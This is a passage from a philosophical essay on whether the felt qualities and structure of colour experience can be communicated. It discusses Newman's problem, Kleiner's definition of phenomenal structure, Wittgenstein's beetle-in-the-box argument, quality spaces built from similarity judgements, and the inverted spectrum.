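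Someone could still doubt whether Ana and Ben mean the same by "alike", since what Ben calls likeness might be some other felt relation that holds in the same cases. This is harder to make sense of than a swap of red and green. If two patches look exactly alike to Ben, he can't see an edge where they meet, so what he calls likeness is tied to his ability to tell things apart. The look of red doesn't seem to be tied to an ability in this way. But a critic may say that a tie to an ability leaves open how likeness feels. Anyone who takes the doubt this far should probably conclude that people can communicate even less than the thesis allows.

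### Lyre's spatial and temporal relations

Lyre, a philosopher who accepts the individuation thesis, takes up Russell's repair. He thinks the brain has its own Newman problem. Light, pressure and chemicals all reach it as nerve impulses. The nature of the causes is lost and only relations among the impulses remain, so it is unclear how a brain state could stand for one thing in the world and not another.

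Lyre answers that the nerves preserve some relations between stimuli. When something touches Ana's arm at one spot and then at another, two separate nerve fibres fire, one after the other. The impulses don't resemble the pressure, but they really do occur in different places and at successive times, just as the touches did. He thinks this connection extends to the other senses because the senses overlap. A black surface in the sun looks black and also feels hot, and people can hear a deep bass note and feel it in the stomach.

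This answer doesn't bring the quality of experience back in, because the relation whose nature Lyre specifies is physical. In his example, three things are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart. Anyone can pick out each one by its distances from the other two, without knowing anything else about them.

But it isn't clear that the answer works, because two impulses can occur one after the other without anything in the brain registering that they did. Russell raised a version of this worry in his own book. He argued that we never perceive the relation between events at different times, but infer their order from a relation we perceive between a present percept and a present recollection. He also held that the directions we see need share only their logical properties with physical directions. If he is right, we know even space and time only as structure, and both Russell's letter and Lyre's argument need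 a further step.

Lyre's question also differs from the one about Ana and Ben. As Kleiner notes, Lyre asks what an individual's brain can represent, not what people assert when they describe the structure of experience. Even if he is right that brains have direct access to relations such as *before* and *beside*, the likeness of red to orange is neither of these, so we would still need another explanation of its nature.

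### Kleiner's definition of phenomenal structure

Kleiner thinks the trouble comes from a careless definition. When researchers say that experience has a certain structure, they usually require only that the items in the structure are phenomenal properties, such as being presented with red, and that the relation exists. Newman's argument shows that the second requirement is always met. Kleiner therefore adds a third, that something in the experience must correspond to the relation, such as a felt likeness between two shades. So that this correspondence isn't arbitrary, the felt relation must be preserved by exactly those changes of experience that preserve the mathematical one.

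In her first table, Ana rates red and yellow 4, red and blue 4, and red and green 1. If a rating of 4 reflects a felt relation between the colours, that relation should persist when red beside yellow changes to red beside blue, and disappear when it changes to red beside green. A moderate felt likeness behaves this way. We could also make up a relation by listing pairs, so that it holds only between red and blue and between yellow and green. Probably nothing in Ana's experience comes and goes with that relation. If so, it isn't part of the structure of her experience, even though it exists as a set of pairs.

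This solves Newman's problem in the sense that claims about phenomenal structure can now be false. An odd consequence, Kleiner argues, is that a single relation can't qualify if it has no non-trivial symmetry, because no change of experience would then preserve it. Several relations can qualify even if together they have no non-trivial symmetry, provided each has one on its own. The definition therefore excludes structures like Carnap's railway network, in which one relation is enough to identify every station. Kleiner suggests that someone may find a better definition, but he is also willing to accept the result, because he thinks structure is meaningful only so far as we can probe it by varying things.

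Kleiner presents the definition as a challenge to Chalmers's claim that something extra-logical is needed. The definition doesn't name any particular quality or felt relation, but it does use the word "phenomenal", which isn't a term of logic, and someone who had never had an experience could not learn from the definition what the word means. If we removed the word, so that the definition required only some property or other that behaves in the right way, we would again need to ask which properties count. The definition therefore brings quality back in a general form, because the hearer has to know what it is for a relation to be felt, though not what Ana's experiences are like.

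Ben also learns less from the definition than he did from the word "alike". If Ana told him only that her four experiences have a ring structure in Kleiner's sense, he would know that some felt relation connects each of them to two others. He would not know whether neighbours on the ring resemble each other or clash unless she named the relation.

People can usually do this for one another in ordinary language, which may be why few scientists have noticed the problem. Kleiner thinks it matters most for animals and machines, including language models, which he says do not use language as we do. His main example is integrated information theory, which assigns a mathematical structure to a physical system in a given state and holds that this structure specifies what the system experiences. The theory doesn't include a translation from the parts of the structure into felt relations. With the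 usual definition, its claim about the character of a system's experience would be trivially true of any system with the right number of phenomenal properties. With Kleiner's definition the claim could be false, but to test it we would have to find out which relations the system feels, and we could not rely on the system's own reports.

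## Wittgenstein's beetle in the box

Ana and Ben may not be able to share the word "red" if each of them knows what it stands for only from their own case. Russell held a similar view in his 1918 lectures, where he said that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker, because people can name only what they are directly acquainted with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, these lectures probably inspired the attack on private meanings in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein argued that if a word stood for something only its speaker could know, that thing would make no difference to what the word meant.

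### A language only one person could understand

Wittgenstein asked whether there could be a language whose words refer to "what only the speaker can know", her immediate private sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in code is not an example, because someone could decipher it. Ordinary talk about pain is not an example either, because other people can learn the words and very often know when the speaker is in pain. Wittgenstein suggested that a child who hurts himself first cries, and that adults then teach him exclamations and later sentences, until he says "it hurts" instead of crying. The words replace the crying and do not describe it.

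To get a private language, we have to take these natural expressions away. Suppose that Ana has a sensation with no connection to anything she does, and writes "S" in her diary whenever she has it. She can't explain "S" to anyone. She can only concentrate on the sensation and tell herself that this is S. A week later she writes "S" again. If "S" means whatever she is feeling now, she can't be wrong, but then she isn't claiming anything. If it means the sensation she named last week, something has to settle what counts as the same sensation, and she has only her impression that this one does. Wittgenstein concluded that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and that we therefore can't talk about "correct" here at all.

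The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reads this as a doubt about whether Ana set up any rule last week that she could now remember or forget. Many commentators have instead taken it as a worry about whether her memory is reliable, but the entry rejects that reading because an unreliable memory is still a memory of something. Wittgenstein compared checking one such memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

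Wittgenstein then gave "S" a use. Suppose Ana finds that whenever she has the sensation she calls "S", an instrument shows that her blood pressure is rising. She can now report the rise without the instrument, and her reports are just as good even if she misidentifies the sensation every time. "S" now has a meaning that anyone could learn, and the private sensation contributes nothing to it.

### The boxes

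The beetle story is about a word that everyone shares, unlike Ana's "S", which she tried to define for herself. Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". People can see inside their own boxes but never inside one another's, and each of them claims to have learned what a beetle is purely from the one he has. The things in the boxes might all be different, and they might constantly change. Wittgenstein wrote that if the word "beetle" nevertheless had a use among these people, it would not be the name of a thing, because a box might even be empty.

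He didn't describe the use, but it is easy to invent one. Perhaps people ask after each other's beetles when they meet, and say "my beetle is restless" when they would like to go home. None of this requires the boxes to hold the same thing. Wittgenstein said that we can "divide through" by the thing in the box, and that it cancels out, much as 6*k* divided by 3*k* is 2 whatever *k* is. (The comparison is not perfect, since *k* can't be zero and a box can be empty.)

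We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Each person can see only what is in her own box.
2. The word "beetle" has a use that everyone shares. People teach it to children, understand one another when they say it and correct anyone who gets it wrong.
3. This use would be the same whatever the boxes held, since nobody teaches, understands or corrects the word by looking into another person's box.
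4. What a word means in a shared language depends only on its shared use.
5. So what is in the boxes plays no part in what "beetle" means.

Wittgenstein did not number these steps, and he did not state the fourth in this passage. The third step depends on the further assumption that the thing in a person's box has no regular effect on what she does. If some boxes held wasps, their owners would shout on opening them, and the neighbours would learn something from the shouting. The assumption is harmless in a story about boxes, but sensations do affect what people do.

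Wittgenstein concluded that if we treat "pain" as the name of an object that only its owner can see, the object drops out as irrelevant. But pain is obviously relevant when people talk about pain, so we should stop thinking of "pain" as such a name. His conclusion is about how a word gets its meaning, and it doesn't imply that there are no pains or that they don't matter.

Wittgenstein has an imaginary critic make that mistake. The critic says there is surely a difference between someone who groans in pain and someone who groans without it. Wittgenstein agrees, asking what difference could be greater, but the critic complains that he still keeps concluding that the sensation is a nothing. "Not at all", Wittgenstein answers, it is "not a Something, but not a Nothing either". He adds that a nothing would serve just as well as a something about which nothing could be said. He means that people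 really are in pain, but that a pain is not an object hidden behind their behaviour. He also denied being a behaviourist in disguise, someone who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction.

Readers may reasonably find this unsatisfying, since Wittgenstein tells us which picture of pain to give up but not what a pain is. He would have been suspicious of the demand to say what it is. He thought philosophers go wrong when they speak of inner processes and states, leave their nature undecided, and assume they will learn more later. He compared this to the move in a conjuring trick that the audience thinks is innocent.

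### Unsayable or irrelevant

Wittgenstein also discussed colour. He wrote that if experience were private, the essential thing would be that nobody knows whether other people have the same experience or a different one. One part of mankind might then have one visual impression of red and another part a different one, though nobody could verify it. Some readers have thought that he accepted this possibility, as Poincaré did with the cherry and the leaf. Stern argues in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum* that Wittgenstein was only drawing out a consequence of the view that experience is private. Stern agrees with the philosopher Philippa Foot, who wrote that according to Wittgenstein "we merely think we understand the words we use" when we state the hypothesis.

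Stern also translates a 1937 manuscript that works as a colour version of the beetle. Everyone is born with a board of colour samples that nobody else sees. When a child learns the word "red", he writes it next to one of his samples, and from then on he compares an object with his board before he names its colour. He uses colour words just as other people do, but we somehow find out that he has written "red" next to a green sample. Wittgenstein asked why we should say that the child meant green all along and everyone had misunderstood him, rather than that what is on his board is irrelevant to what he means.

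He seems to be right that nobody misunderstood anybody. But in this story someone does get to look in the box, and she discovers that the boards are different. The example therefore supports the claim that private samples don't settle what words mean, but not the claim that it makes no sense to suppose that the samples differ.

Schlick and Wittgenstein agree that a word's meaning doesn't depend on private content, but Schlick thought that hearers fill in a content that nobody can express. Wittgenstein thought that understanding a word doesn't involve filling anything in, so a sentence doesn't leave anything out.

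Schlick and Wittgenstein also differed over what sentences do. Schlick thought of a sentence as a kind of picture, whereas Wittgenstein wrote that the paradox about sensations disappears only if we give up the idea that language always serves one purpose, to convey thoughts. A child who says "it hurts" where he would once have cried is not giving a picture of his pain, so it makes little sense to complain that the picture is incomplete. Philipp, in *Philosophical Investigations 293*, discusses a different interpretation by Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka, on which Wittgenstein believed that pains and other sensations really are private events, which would bring him closer to Schlick.

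On the more usual reading, Wittgenstein had no use for the word "ineffable" in its strong sense, in which no system of symbols could convey what an experience is like. An experience can be ineffable in that sense only if it has something that words fail to convey. He imagined someone insisting that a Something accompanies his cry of pain, and that this is what is important and frightful, and asked whom we are telling this and on what occasion. The person might retreat to saying only that he has *something*, but "has" and "something" also belong to our common language, so he must be able to justify his use of them to others. Wittgenstein compared such a claim to saying that a man has something when we don't know whether it is money, debts or an empty till. He did not deny that experience can be ineffable in the weaker sense of being too rich for the words people actually use.

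Wittgenstein's argument doesn't lead to the individuation thesis either. On his account, "pain" gets its meaning from what people do and say when someone is hurt, not from pain's position among other experiences.

### Causes and natural expressions

Unlike the beetle, a toothache has typical causes, such as a rotten tooth, and typical effects, such as holding one's jaw. Perhaps "toothache" refers to the sensation with those causes and effects. If so, the sensation doesn't drop out of consideration, because the word refers to it.

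Defenders of Wittgenstein can accept most of this, since he thought that a child may learn "pain" through the natural expression of pain. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *What We Can Learn about Phenomenal Concepts from Wittgenstein's Private Language*, argues that a language is private when its words have only an accidental connection with anything outside the mind. He thinks we can know by introspection that we are having the experience of blue only after we have learned that blue is the colour that usually causes it. On this reading the beetle argument applies only to words of a private language, and "toothache" is not one of them.

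But "toothache" could then refer to one sensation in Ana and another in Ben, just as "green" could once we drop the Circle's criterion of meaning. This brings back something like Schlick's content, as what the word refers to rather than as part of its shared meaning. Wittgenstein considered a similar proposal, that "red" signifies something known to us all and also, for each person, something known only to him. He answered that this doesn't help us understand how the word functions. That seems true, but someone might believe in private qualities for reasons other than explaining how words function.

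### Naming an experience directly

Another reply is that a person can form a concept directly from her own experience, before she connects it with anything public. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Private Language Argument*, Papineau defends such concepts with a story from Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna, who has been held captive in a black-and-white room, is let out into a vestibule with coloured patches on the walls, but she doesn't know which colour is which. She looks at a blue patch, attends to the new experience and names it "senso". Papineau thinks that the word already refers to that kind of experience. According to de Sá Pereira, Papineau had earlier suggested that a first experience leaves a template in the brain, and that a person classifies later experiences by whether they match it.

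Many philosophers who think that everything is physical want there to be concepts like this. They imagine a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen blue. When she sees it, she seems to learn something. They say she gains a new concept of a fact she already knew, so her discovery doesn't show that there are non-physical facts. Papineau concludes that we must reject Wittgenstein's argument.

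Marianna is not in the diarist's position, however. She already speaks a language, and she knows that what she is naming is an experience. Wittgenstein wrote that much has to be ready in a language before mere naming makes sense, and Marianna has all of it. Other people could also, in principle, check her use of "senso" against a template in her brain, without relying on her impressions. They could then come to understand the word, whereas Wittgenstein was asking about words that nobody else could understand. Prinz and Pris, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, also hold that phenomenal concepts are consistent with the private language argument, provided we understand both correctly.

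De Sá Pereira goes further and denies that Marianna can do what Papineau describes. He relies on Wittgenstein's remark that if we point at anything when we exclaim how blue the sky is, we point at the sky. When we try to attend to the blueness of an experience, he argues, we attend instead to the blueness of what we are looking at, so we find no inner sample to name. His argument is more plausible for the sky than for a headache, which has no object that others can look at. Wittgenstein seems to have thought that even this contrast depends on circumstances. If the leaves of some plant had patches that caused pain when we touched them, he wrote, we would speak of pain-patches as we now speak of red patches.

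Even if "senso" is a legitimate word, Marianna's case supports the communication thesis, because nothing she says could give her concept to someone born blind. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that such a person lacks only the ability to pick out blue things by looking, which is part of the use of "blue". I doubt that this is all he lacks. Someone in the black-and-white room could sort blue things perfectly with a colour meter, and most people would still say that she learned something when she first saw the sky.

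### Is the argument verificationist?

The fourth step of the beetle argument, that meaning depends only on shared use, can look like the Vienna Circle's criterion of meaning in another form. If it is, anyone who rejects the criterion can reject the argument. In related notes from the 1930s, Wittgenstein wrote that the idea of seeing red "loses its use" if we can never know whether others see something utterly different. Stern reports that the philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block read these notes as verificationist.

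Stern replies that there is no good reason to equate having a use with having a procedure for checking. People use "ouch" without anyone verifying it. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes Barry Stroud, who thought that Wittgenstein's text contains no theory linking behavioural criteria to mental concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly defends the diary argument, on which the trouble with "S" is that nothing has settled what would count as a mistake, not that Ana can't detect one. The entry argues that, for the same reason, Wittgenstein need not rule out a person who grows up alone on an island and invents a language. The islander lives among things that don't depend on his impressions, so he can get their names right or wrong.

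Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, distinguishes three interpretations of the argument and thinks none succeeds. But the claim that private differences don't affect what shared words mean is weaker than the Vienna Circle's verifiability criterion, and one can accept it and still believe that some true statements can't be verified.

But the weaker claim does not show that we only seem to understand the supposition that people have different impressions of red. To show that, Wittgenstein usually asked what anyone would do with such a sentence. When his critic protests that "I know how the colour green looks to me" surely makes sense, Wittgenstein answers, "Certainly; what use of the sentence are you thinking of?" Ana might say that she uses sentences like this to wonder how colours look to Ben, and it isn't obvious why that shouldn't count as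 a use. Block (2007), in *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, tries to give her question a definite sense by starting from a single person whose own colour impressions are swapped, a case that Wittgenstein found intelligible.

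## Quality spaces built from judgements of similarity

Schlick assumed that colours have an order, which a blind person could learn from a solid model. Philosophers and psychologists have since worked out how to build such a model, called a quality space, from what people can tell apart and what they find alike. Each point in the space represents a sensory quality, and the distance between two points represents how different those qualities are. Some also think that a quality's place in the space is enough to identify it, so that we could say which quality red is without a sample or the word "red".

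### From matching to sameness

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman tried to derive an order of this kind mainly from one relation, matching. Suppose Ana has three grey cards, A, B and C, each slightly lighter than the one before. She can't tell A from B or B from C, but she can tell A from C. So matching can't be the same as having the same quality, because A and C would then match too. Goodman counted two qualities as identical only if they match exactly the same qualities. By this test A and B differ, because C matches B but not A. Ana's answers also put the cards in order. B lies between A and C because it matches both, and they don't match each other.

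The philosopher Austen Clark (1993) used this test to try to explain how things look and feel without mentioning any qualities, which many philosophers think is impossible. Thompson's (1995) review of Clark's book sets out the steps. Suppose we ask why a tomato looks red to Ana. Scientists might show that the tomato affects an early stage of her visual system much as a red paint chip does, so that anything she can tell from one she can also tell from the other. By Goodman's test, the tomato and the chip then present the same quality. But this explanation is circular, because it relies on a chip that already looks red to her. Clark therefore drops the chip and treats red as a region of a quality space. Ana's judgements of similarity determine how many dimensions the space has, and neuroscientists find out which process in her nervous system is responsible for each one.

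### Finding places for five colours

The usual way to turn similarity judgements into positions in a space is multidimensional scaling. We can try it on Ana's first table of ratings, with orange added. She rates orange 7 for similarity to red and to yellow, and 2 for similarity to green and to blue. These numbers are also invented. Subtracting each rating from 10 gives a table of differences, which psychologists call a dissimilarity matrix.

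| | red | orange | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | – | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| orange | 3 | – | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| yellow | 6 | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
| green | 9 | 8 | 6 | – | 6 |
| blue | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | – |

The aim is to find five points whose distances match these numbers. A program can start from any arrangement, compare its distances with the table, shift the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeat until no small shift helps. Points on a line won't work, because no pair is further apart than red and green or yellow and blue, so both pairs would have to be at the two ends. Points in a plane fit much better. One good arrangement puts red at (4.3, 0), orange at (3, 3), yellow at (0, 4.3), green at (−4.3, 0) and blue at (0, −4.3), which is roughly the colour circle.

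| Pairs | Difference in Ana's table | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange, orange–yellow | 3 | 3.3 |
| red–yellow, yellow–green, green–blue, blue–red | 6 | 6.1 |
| orange–green, orange–blue | 8 | 7.9 |
| red–green, yellow–blue | 9 | 8.6 |

The fit is close but not exact, and extra dimensions can't make it exact. In a flat space with any number of dimensions, the squared sides of a quadrilateral add up to at least as much as its squared diagonals. For the quadrilateral with corners at red, yellow, green and blue, in that order, the squared sides add up to 4 × 36 = 144 and the squared diagonals to 2 × 81 = 162.

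This may not matter much, since Ana probably never meant that red differs from green exactly one and a half times as much as it differs from yellow. The map does put the pairs in the same order as her table. Clark asks only for judgements of relative similarity, such as whether orange or green is more like red, and has the program look for distances that preserve the order. With five colours, the distances can vary a fair amount without changing the order, but each added colour restricts them further.

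The finished map contains more than Ana put in. The point (0, 0) is 4.3 from red, yellow, green and blue. A colour there might be grey, but she has rated no greys, so her ratings don't show that there is any colour there. Kleiner, in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, complains that Clark's last step adds infinitely many points like this one, as well as a measure of distance, without any reference to experience. He can think of no justification for the step except mathematical convenience. We also can't tell from the map what its dimensions are, since we could turn it by any angle without changing the distances. This is partly why Clark needs the neuroscience.

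### Counting noticeable differences

David Rosenthal, another philosopher who helped to develop quality spaces, thinks multidimensional scaling is a useful shortcut but a poor foundation. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (Rosenthal 2025), he objects that people's judgements about their own experiences are unreliable and that nobody can check them independently. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but he doubts that we even know how to think about many other comparisons, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

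Rosenthal starts instead from just-noticeable differences. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for Ana if she can tell them apart but could not do so if they were physically any closer. Experimenters usually decide this statistically, for example by whether she notices the difference in half of the trials. In principle, they could map all the colours she can see by starting with one sample, varying it in every possible way until she notices a change, and repeating this from each new sample until they reach stimuli she can't see. Since she couldn't tell two stimuli apart unless they caused different mental qualities in her, Rosenthal treats this map of stimuli as a map of her qualities. The difference between two qualities is the number of just-noticeable steps between them. If there were 30 steps from red to orange and 90 from red to green, red would differ three times as much from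 green as from orange.

With this method, experimenters can control the stimuli, repeat a trial exactly, and train animals to respond to differences that the animals could never rate. The method also separates the senses. No adjustment to a red light or a sour taste will make a person confuse the two, so the steps never lead from one sense to another. This fits Helmholtz's remark that we can compare sensations for likeness only within a single sense.

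Goodman showed, however, that "just noticeably different from" can hold in one direction only. Suppose Ana has only three greys, D, E and F, from dark to light, and that D matches E but F matches neither. Going up from D, the first grey that looks different from D is F. Going down from F, the first that looks different from F is E. So F is just noticeably different from D, but D is not just noticeably different from F. Rosenthal replies that such irregularities occur in any very fine measurement and that there are standard ways to adjust for them.

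Kleiner's objection seems harder to answer. The number of steps between two stimuli depends on how the experimenter is willing to vary them. If she varies only a light's wavelength, she has to go from red to blue through yellow and green, but if she also mixes lights, she can go through purple. Kleiner reports that Rosenthal, when asked about this, said that stimuli have just one actual physical ordering and that experimenters should use it. Kleiner doubts that this would help experimenters in the laboratory.

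There is also evidence that people can discriminate more than they are aware of. Rosenthal cites experiments reported by Diana Raffman, in which participants judged slightly different colours to be identical, although their performance on a matching task reflected the difference. He concludes that a quality's role in perception is more basic than its appearance, and that conscious qualities can have aspects that aren't conscious. This is a problem if we want a map of phenomenal character, because some differences on Rosenthal's map would make no difference to what an experience is like.

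Rosenthal answers that the subjective appearance of red is how things appear when one sees something red, so a map of what people can perceive also covers appearances, though more coarsely. This tells us which appearance he means, but only by its usual cause, as "the colour of a ripe tomato" does, so it relies on the hearer's own experience. He also claims that we can easily describe a quality to someone who has never experienced it by comparing it with others. This is plausible for someone who has seen red and yellow but not orange, but much less so for someone born blind. Thompson similarly complained that Clark never squarely faced the question whether a complete understanding of these qualities requires having the experiences.

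### Alike in what respect?

Suppose Ana rates how different a red square, a red circle and a blue circle are from one another. She may give the two red shapes a difference of 2 because they share a colour, and the two circles a difference of 2 because they share a shape, but give the red square and the blue circle a difference of 9. No space can contain three points with these distances, because the path from the red square to the blue circle through the red circle is only 4 long, and the direct distance between two points can't be greater than the length of a path through a third.

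We could tell Ana to consider only colour, but that decides in advance which respects belong to the quality. Clark and Rosenthal disagree about a similar case, in which Ana can tell a tone on her left from the same tone on her right. In a later book, Clark argues that place is not one of the tone's qualities, because a sound with the same qualities could come from somewhere else. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that place is different from pitch, loudness and timbre, and he counts heard location as a further quality. More tests of discrimination won't settle the matter, since both agree that she can tell the tones apart.

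The economist Friedrich Hayek, quoted in *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance*, wanted "quality" to cover every respect in which we respond differently to stimuli, including intensity. But distances alone can't represent intensity. A shout is as far from a whisper as the whisper is from the shout, so a model has to add a direction to show which is louder. Qualities with parts are harder still to model. The chord C–E resembles the chord E–G partly because both contain an E, and a map with one point for each chord can record the resemblance but not the shared note.

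The ratings may also reflect something other than how things look. Anyone who learned the colour circle at school can say that orange is close to red without comparing the two, and so can a person born blind. Ana may rate two shades as closer because she calls both of them "green". The setting matters too. Thompson points out that the appropriate dimensions for colour depend on whether people see a colour as belonging to a surface or as filling an opening. A brown surface can look orange when seen alone against darkness. He concludes that psychologists abstract different quality spaces from perception in different situations, and he thinks this may be a problem for Clark's attempt to define qualities by what goes on inside the perceiver.

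### Regions instead of points

In *Modeling Mental Qualities*, Andrew Lee (2021) argues that points are the wrong kind of thing to represent qualities. If Ana looks straight at a crimson card, she sees a specific shade, but if the card is at the edge of her visual field, she may see it only as red. That second experience is less precise, so no single point for a shade of red captures it. Adding a dimension for precision wouldn't help, because the model would still have to assign the experience an exact hue.

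Lee therefore represents each quality by a region, and the less precise the quality, the larger its region. We then have to say how far apart two regions are. Averaging the distances between their points gives the wrong result. Number some hues 1, 2, 3 and 4 and let quality A cover hues 1 and 2. The average distance from A to itself is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so A would be unlike itself. Lee's measure compares each region only with the part of the other that lies outside it:

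*qual(A, B) = [avg(A, B\A) × μ(B\A) + avg(B, A\B) × μ(A\B)] / μ(A ∪ B)*

Here *avg* is the average distance, B\A is the part of B outside A, A ∪ B is A and B combined, and μ is the size of a region. If A is compared with itself, neither region has a part outside the other, so the result is 0. If B covers hues 2 and 3, each average is 1.5 and each outside part has size 1, so the result is (1.5 + 1.5)/3 = 1.

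This measure can put a precise blue at the same distance from a precise green as from a vague one, even though the blue and the precise green are alike in being precise. Lee adds a second measure for precision, the size of the smaller region divided by the size of the larger. He doubts that there is any fact about how to combine the two measures into one overall degree of similarity. If he is right, even a well-behaved pair of colours has no single degree of similarity.

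Regions also explain why A can match B, and B match C, without A matching C. Let C cover hues 3 and 4. A overlaps B and B overlaps C, so Ana can't be sure that the cards in either pair differ. A and C don't overlap, so she can be sure that they differ. Lee suggests estimating the chance that she gives this set of answers by multiplying the overlap of A and B, the overlap of B and C, and one minus the overlap of A and C. The overlaps are half, half and zero, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or one in four. He allows that noise and other influences on judgement may complicate the real relationship.

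Lee infers that experiences have a kind of structure that the colours of things lack, since a card isn't itself vaguely red. Ana can also tell Ben how precise her experience was, for example by saying that the card looked red but no particular shade of red. The structure she can communicate therefore includes more than similarity.

### When a structure belongs to experience

Since a quality space can contain points and numbers that nobody experiences, we need a way to tell which parts of it describe experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, show that the usual definition of phenomenal structure, which Newman's argument also undermines, is too permissive. If Ana's map satisfies the definition, so does the same map with every distance doubled or tripled. We could also divide her colours into two groups at random and treat only those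 groups as regions, or treat every set of colours as a region. These two structures are incompatible, yet we can show that both satisfy the definition without looking at any colours.

Their remedy is the one Kleiner uses against Newman's problem, which is to require that something felt persists through exactly those changes of experience that preserve the mathematical relation. Suppose Ana looks at a red reference chip with a green chip on its left and an orange one on its right. The left chip looks less like the reference than the right one does, and it is also further from red in her table (9 against 3). If we replace the green chip with a yellow one, the left chip is still further from red in the table (6 against 3) and still looks less like red. If we instead swap the original two chips, or replace them with yellow and blue (6 against 6), the left chip is no longer further from red in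 the table, and it no longer looks less like red than the right one does.

Kleiner and Ludwig show that relative similarity passes the test, which is not surprising, because they define the ordering by which chip looks less similar. They treat it as an empirical question whether the ordering is transitive. If one chip looks less like red than a second, and the second looks less like red than a third, the ordering is transitive only if the first also looks less like red than the third. The test is more informative for structures that come from elsewhere. For the distance of 8.6 between red and green to belong to Ana's experience, something in the experience would have to stay the same exactly when that number does. Kleiner thinks we experience colours as more or less alike but not as a certain number of steps apart. So the order of her ratings passes more easily than the distances on her map,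 and the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that those distances belong to her experience.

### Which comes first?

People who build quality spaces disagree about whether similarities fix the qualities. In *A Theory of Sentience* (Clark 2000), a quality space is an ordering of qualities by relative similarity. Rosenthal objects that if similarity is basic, each quality depends on its relations to every other quality in the space. Someone who had never experienced violet would then, it seems, have a slightly different experience of red. On Rosenthal's theory, a quality is whatever lets a person tell a certain stimulus from its closest neighbours, and we work out how similar two qualities are by counting the just noticeable steps between them.

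Suppose Ana takes up painting and begins to rate turquoise as closer to green than before. Her experience of turquoise may have changed, but she may also say that she had overlooked a likeness that was there all along. If she can be right about that, her ratings can be mistaken, so they don't determine the qualities of her experience. A defender of similarity could say that the qualities depend on how alike the colours really are, whatever ratings she gives. But that leaves the question of what makes the colours alike, and the natural answer is how each one looks: orange, for example, is like red because it looks reddish.

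That answer explains less than it appears to, since "reddish" may only mean "like red". Clark can offer a better one. If the processes in Ana's nervous system that respond to red and orange are close together on the dimensions neuroscientists identify, this could explain both which qualities she has and how alike they are, and neither would be more basic than the other. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities will dispute whether this explains the qualities themselves or only their arrangement.

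Multidimensional scaling can't settle which view is right, because its only input is numbers and it would give the same map on either view. Someone who thinks that the qualities come first can accept Ana's table, the five points and Lee's regions, and regard them all as describing how her intrinsic qualities happen to be related. Kleiner makes the general point that using a mathematical structure to describe experience doesn't commit anyone to the claim that the structure individuates the experiences. The usefulness of quality spaces therefore gives little support to the individuation thesis.

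## The inverted spectrum

Those who think the qualities of experience are more basic than the relations between them need a reason to think the same quality could have a different place among the others. The usual reason is the inverted spectrum, in which tomatoes give Ben the experience that lettuces give Ana, while all the relations between color experiences are the same for both.

### Locke and Lewis

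Unwin's *Explaining colour phenomenology* traces the idea of an inverted spectrum back at least to the Cyrenaics, a school of ancient Greek philosophers. The best-known early version is in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Nobody could ever know, he wrote, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and both would sort flowers equally well. Locke argued that neither man's idea would be false, because the look of blue is a mark by which we tell violets from other things, and any mark works if the same things always produce it.

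Locke believed that people's ideas are mostly alike. He said there were many reasons to think so but gave none, and added that the contrary supposition would be "of little use" even if someone proved it. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had already guessed that few people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* reports some evidence for small differences, from a 1968 experiment with 50 people. The wavelength of the light that looked pure green to them, neither bluish nor yellowish, varied from 490 to 520 nanometres. But these people would disagree aloud about which lights look bluish, so their differences are not hidden like the one Locke had in mind.

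Unlike Schlick, C. I. Lewis thought the question had some meaning, and in *Mind and the World Order* (1929) he used the case to separate concepts from felt qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* quotes his supposition that "my whole spectrum should be exactly the reverse of yours". Lewis thought that two such people could communicate perfectly, provided that the reversal didn't affect which colours they could tell apart or how they related them. On his account, people who share a concept share a pattern of relations. If Ana and Ben both apply "red" to tomatoes, place it next to orange and oppose it to green, they have the same concept of red, whatever either of them sees. Lewis brought the word "qualia" into modern philosophy for the felt qualities. He called them ineffable in the strong sense, because they might differ between two minds without anyone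 being able to find out.

### The argument

Locke and Lewis both took felt qualities for granted. Later philosophers used inversion to argue for them, and we can set out the argument in four premises:

1. We can conceive of two people whose experiences stand in all the same relations but whose colour qualities are swapped.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, relations do not fix the quality of an experience, so the quality is intrinsic.
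4. What people say depends only on the relations, so they could never communicate the difference.

The third premise looks almost trivial, but it depends on the list of relations being complete. Most of the dispute is about the first two.

### Can anyone describe the case?

Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, credits the philosopher Bernard Harrison with the objection that colours can't swap qualities and keep their relations to one another, because some of those relations are part of how the colours look. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, whereas red doesn't look like a mixture of anything. If tomatoes look to Ben the way oranges look to Ana, he should say that tomatoes look like a mixture. If we stipulate that he doesn't, we have given him a look of orange that isn't a mixture, and it is hard to know what that would be. Similarly, nobody can describe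 a series of whole numbers in which 3 and 4 have swapped places and everything else is the same, because a number that comes after 4 isn't 3.

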